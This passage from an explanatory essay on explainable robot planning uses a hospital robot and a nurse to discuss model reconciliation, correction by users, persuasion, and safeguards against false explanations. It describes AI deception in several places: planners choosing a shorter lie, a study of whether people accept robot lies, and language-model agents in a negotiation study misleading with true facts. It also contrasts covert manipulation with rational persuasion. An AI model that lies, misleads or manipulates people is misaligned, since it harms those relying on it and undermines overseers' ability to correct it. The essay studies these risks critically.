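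One of the researchers and the language model itself graded the answers, and their grades agreed closely. The tests show that the system can identify a disagreement when somebody asks the right kind of question, but they do not show whether users find the answers helpful.

A more ambitious idea is to have a language model stand in for the human, so the robot can ask it what a nurse would probably believe. This depends on theory of mind, the ability to track what others know and think. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), language models now match people on static tests of this ability, but they still don't reliably use what they represent about beliefs to plan actions. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether tests designed for people are valid for language models at all. It reports that models such as GPT-4, now very old, passed a classic test but sometimes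 failed reworded versions.

Some of these failures came from missing knowledge about the world, such as the fact that people can see into a transparent bag. A robot could make a similar mistake by telling a nurse that the main corridor is closed while she stands in front of its closed doors. Passing such tests wouldn't be enough either, because they are typically short stories that contain all the relevant facts, whereas what this nurse believes depends on things like which notices she read this morning.

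### When the nurse is right

Suppose the patients near the lift moved to another ward last night. The nurse knows this, but the robot doesn't. The noise penalty no longer has a purpose, so the lift's true cost is 6, and the robot should take it instead of the outer corridor, which has a cost of 9.

Model reconciliation would make matters worse, because it treats every difference between the two models as the nurse's mistake. The robot would tell her about the sleeping patients to correct her. Whether she can correct the robot instead depends on how much of its reasoning it reveals:

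| The robot's explanation | What the nurse can work out |
| --- | --- |
| This is the best route | Nothing |
| The lift costs 11 | The robot's figure is higher than hers |
| The lift has a noise penalty of 5 | The robot takes noise into account |
| The lift has a noise penalty of 5 because patients are asleep beside it | The robot doesn't know that the patients have moved |
| The same, "according to yesterday's bed list" | Why the robot is wrong, and what needs updating |

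She needs to hear the outdated fact to spot the error, but a short explanation may leave it out. If the robot assumes she already knows about the sleeping patients, it has no reason to mention them, and she won't notice the mistake. Facts that seem redundant can therefore be useful when the robot may be wrong.

A human who knows better than the agent needs a way to correct it. RADAR, a decision-support system that Sreedharan and colleagues describe, lets the user accept or reject each correction it offers. In their example, a commander is planning how to fight a fire, and RADAR's plan includes alerting the fire chief several times. When the commander asks why, RADAR explains that the chief must be alerted before rescuers are deployed and before big engines are. The commander accepts the first rule but rejects the second, so RADAR updates its own model and makes a new plan.

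Besch and colleagues let the user reply to an explanation. If the robot says it can't use the microwave because the door is closed, the user can answer that the door is open, and the program overwrites the robot's model. This works for facts about the current scene, but teaching the robot a new skill or a new kind of object may require an expert. Moorman, Zhao and colleagues assume from the start that either side may be wrong, and use a language model to guide a conversation in which both sides can supply missing facts.

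In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) go further and recommend that robots add explanations to their own knowledge once people have validated them. This could save the robot from repeating a mistake, but people may approve an explanation just because it sounds plausible. If the nurse hadn't heard about the move, she would have confirmed that patients were asleep by the lift.

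A nurse can also be wrong, so the robot shouldn't accept every correction without question. The risk depends on the correction. If she wrongly says the main corridor has reopened, the robot wastes a trip to a closed door, but if she wrongly says the patients have moved, it wakes them. The robot might therefore act on the first report immediately but check the second against the current bed list.

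### When nobody is mistaken

Now suppose the patients are still there. The nurse knows about the closure and the noise penalty, but she has a patient in pain and thinks a penalty of 5 is too high. Her mental model of the robot is correct, and the robot's route is the best one in that model, so there is nothing for model reconciliation to correct. Repeating that the penalty is 5 would not address her objection.

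An explanation can still show whether the disagreement matters. The robot switches to the lift if the penalty is below 3, so if she thinks it should be 4, she and the robot would still choose the same route. If she thinks it should be 2, the robot can describe the consequences, such as how many minutes the lift would save and how many patients it would wake. It can also tell her who set the penalty, since that person can justify it or change it.

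Another response is to treat her question as a request. *RADAR-X* (2020) describes an extension of RADAR that takes the alternative a user asks about as a sign of preferences they haven't stated. If the alternative is possible, the system suggests a plan that includes it. If it isn't, the system explains why and then does one of three things:

- It suggests a plan that keeps as much of the alternative as possible.
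- It lists all the largest parts of the alternative that are achievable, and the user picks one.
- It shows which of the requested actions conflict, and the user decides which to give up.

RADAR-X is meant for people in charge of the plan, such as mission planners. A nurse who asks about the lift may not have the authority to decide that the patients should put up with the noise. The robot would then need to pass her objection on to someone with that authority.

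The robot could also try to change her mind. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion by language models, distinguishes rational persuasion, which uses open arguments that anyone can question, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. The robot would be using rational persuasion if it told her why the hospital values the patients' sleep. It would be manipulating her if it mentioned complaints from relatives because it had learned that she gives in whenever it does.

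### Explanations that are false

A robot that knows what people believe can also mislead them. When Chakraborti and colleagues introduced model reconciliation in 2017, they noted that the planner could give explanations it knows are false unless every correction is required to match its own model.

In the hospital example, the robot has to tell the nurse two true facts, the closure and the noise penalty, to make its route look best to her. One false statement would be enough: "The outer corridor only costs 3." In her model, that is lower than both the main corridor at 4 and the lift at 6. A program that looks for the shortest explanation would therefore choose the lie if it were allowed to.

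The robot could use the same trick to make a bad plan look good. If it had carelessly gone past the sleeping patients, it could claim that the outer corridor was closed too, which would make the lift look like the right choice.

A lie can involve any change to a model, so finding one can take more computation than finding a true explanation, which is limited to actual differences between the two models. Sreedharan and colleagues observe that telling the truth may therefore be easier, but they also suggest ways to narrow the search for lies, such as only hiding facts or using a language model to invent believable new ones.

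Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, studied whether people would accept such lies if they helped the team. They asked 147 people to imagine two teammates searching a building after an earthquake. In one scenario, the first teammate takes a long route because rubble blocks several paths. Explaining this truthfully would mean listing all the blockages, but falsely claiming that one particular door is blocked would make the route look sensible. Participants rated whether the lie was acceptable. One group imagined telling it to a human, another judged a robot that told it to a human, and the third imagined telling it to a robot.

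Participants were sharply divided over lying to a teammate. They were most willing to lie to a robot, with about 60% in favour. When they heard that the teammate would probably find out, support for the lie disappeared in the two groups with a human teammate, but not in the group with a robot. Participants were much more comfortable with a true but simplified explanation, that two parts of the building were not connected, even though the teammate hadn't used this fact to plan the route. Only 15% objected to giving this explanation to a human.

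This is weak evidence that people would tolerate lies from robots. Nobody in the study imagined being the person who was lied to. The questions also stated that the lie would achieve its purpose, which a real robot can't guarantee. Sreedharan and colleagues add that people may well be more critical of a robot that lied than of one that made an honest mistake.

The researchers compare these lies to the lies doctors have told patients for their own good. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018), a longer version of the paper, points out two problems with the comparison. A doctor's deception is supposed to help patients recover their independence, but relationships between people and machines generally have no such purpose. Placebos also rely on trust, so they stop working once people know that doctors use them. Similarly, a nurse who caught the robot in one useful lie would have reason to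 doubt its true explanations.

The most direct safeguard is to keep the original rule and allow only corrections that match the robot's model. A separate program could enforce this by comparing each statement with the model before the robot makes it. *Truthful AI* (2021) similarly raises the possibility of building AI systems that never contradict their own beliefs, and calls such systems honest.

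But a robot can mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose it takes the lift and tells the nurse only that the main corridor is closed. This is true, and she now thinks the lift, at 6, is the best route, but only because she doesn't know about the sleeping patients. Language models already mislead in this way. *Trilemma* (2026) had language-model agents negotiate over staffing for the people they represented. Most of the agents deceived the other side, mainly by using true facts in misleading ways. For example, some admitted that their client was badly prepared for a task but presented this as a chance to learn. Most of the 28 agents that did not deceive avoided factual statements and declined to explain their preferences, even when pressed.

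The stable explanations from model reconciliation could offer some protection, although Sreedharan and colleagues designed them for a different purpose. A stable explanation must remain valid whatever else the person later learns about the robot's model. "The main corridor is closed" fails this test as a justification for taking the lift, because the lift stops looking best once the nurse hears about the noise penalty. The false claim that the outer corridor costs 3 also fails, once she learns that it costs 9.

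These safeguards don't help if the robot's own model is wrong, as it was when the patients had moved. The nurse could correct that mistake only because the robot told her its real reason for avoiding the lift. If it had told her instead that the outer corridor costs 3, she might have corrected the number, but she would not have known to mention the patients.
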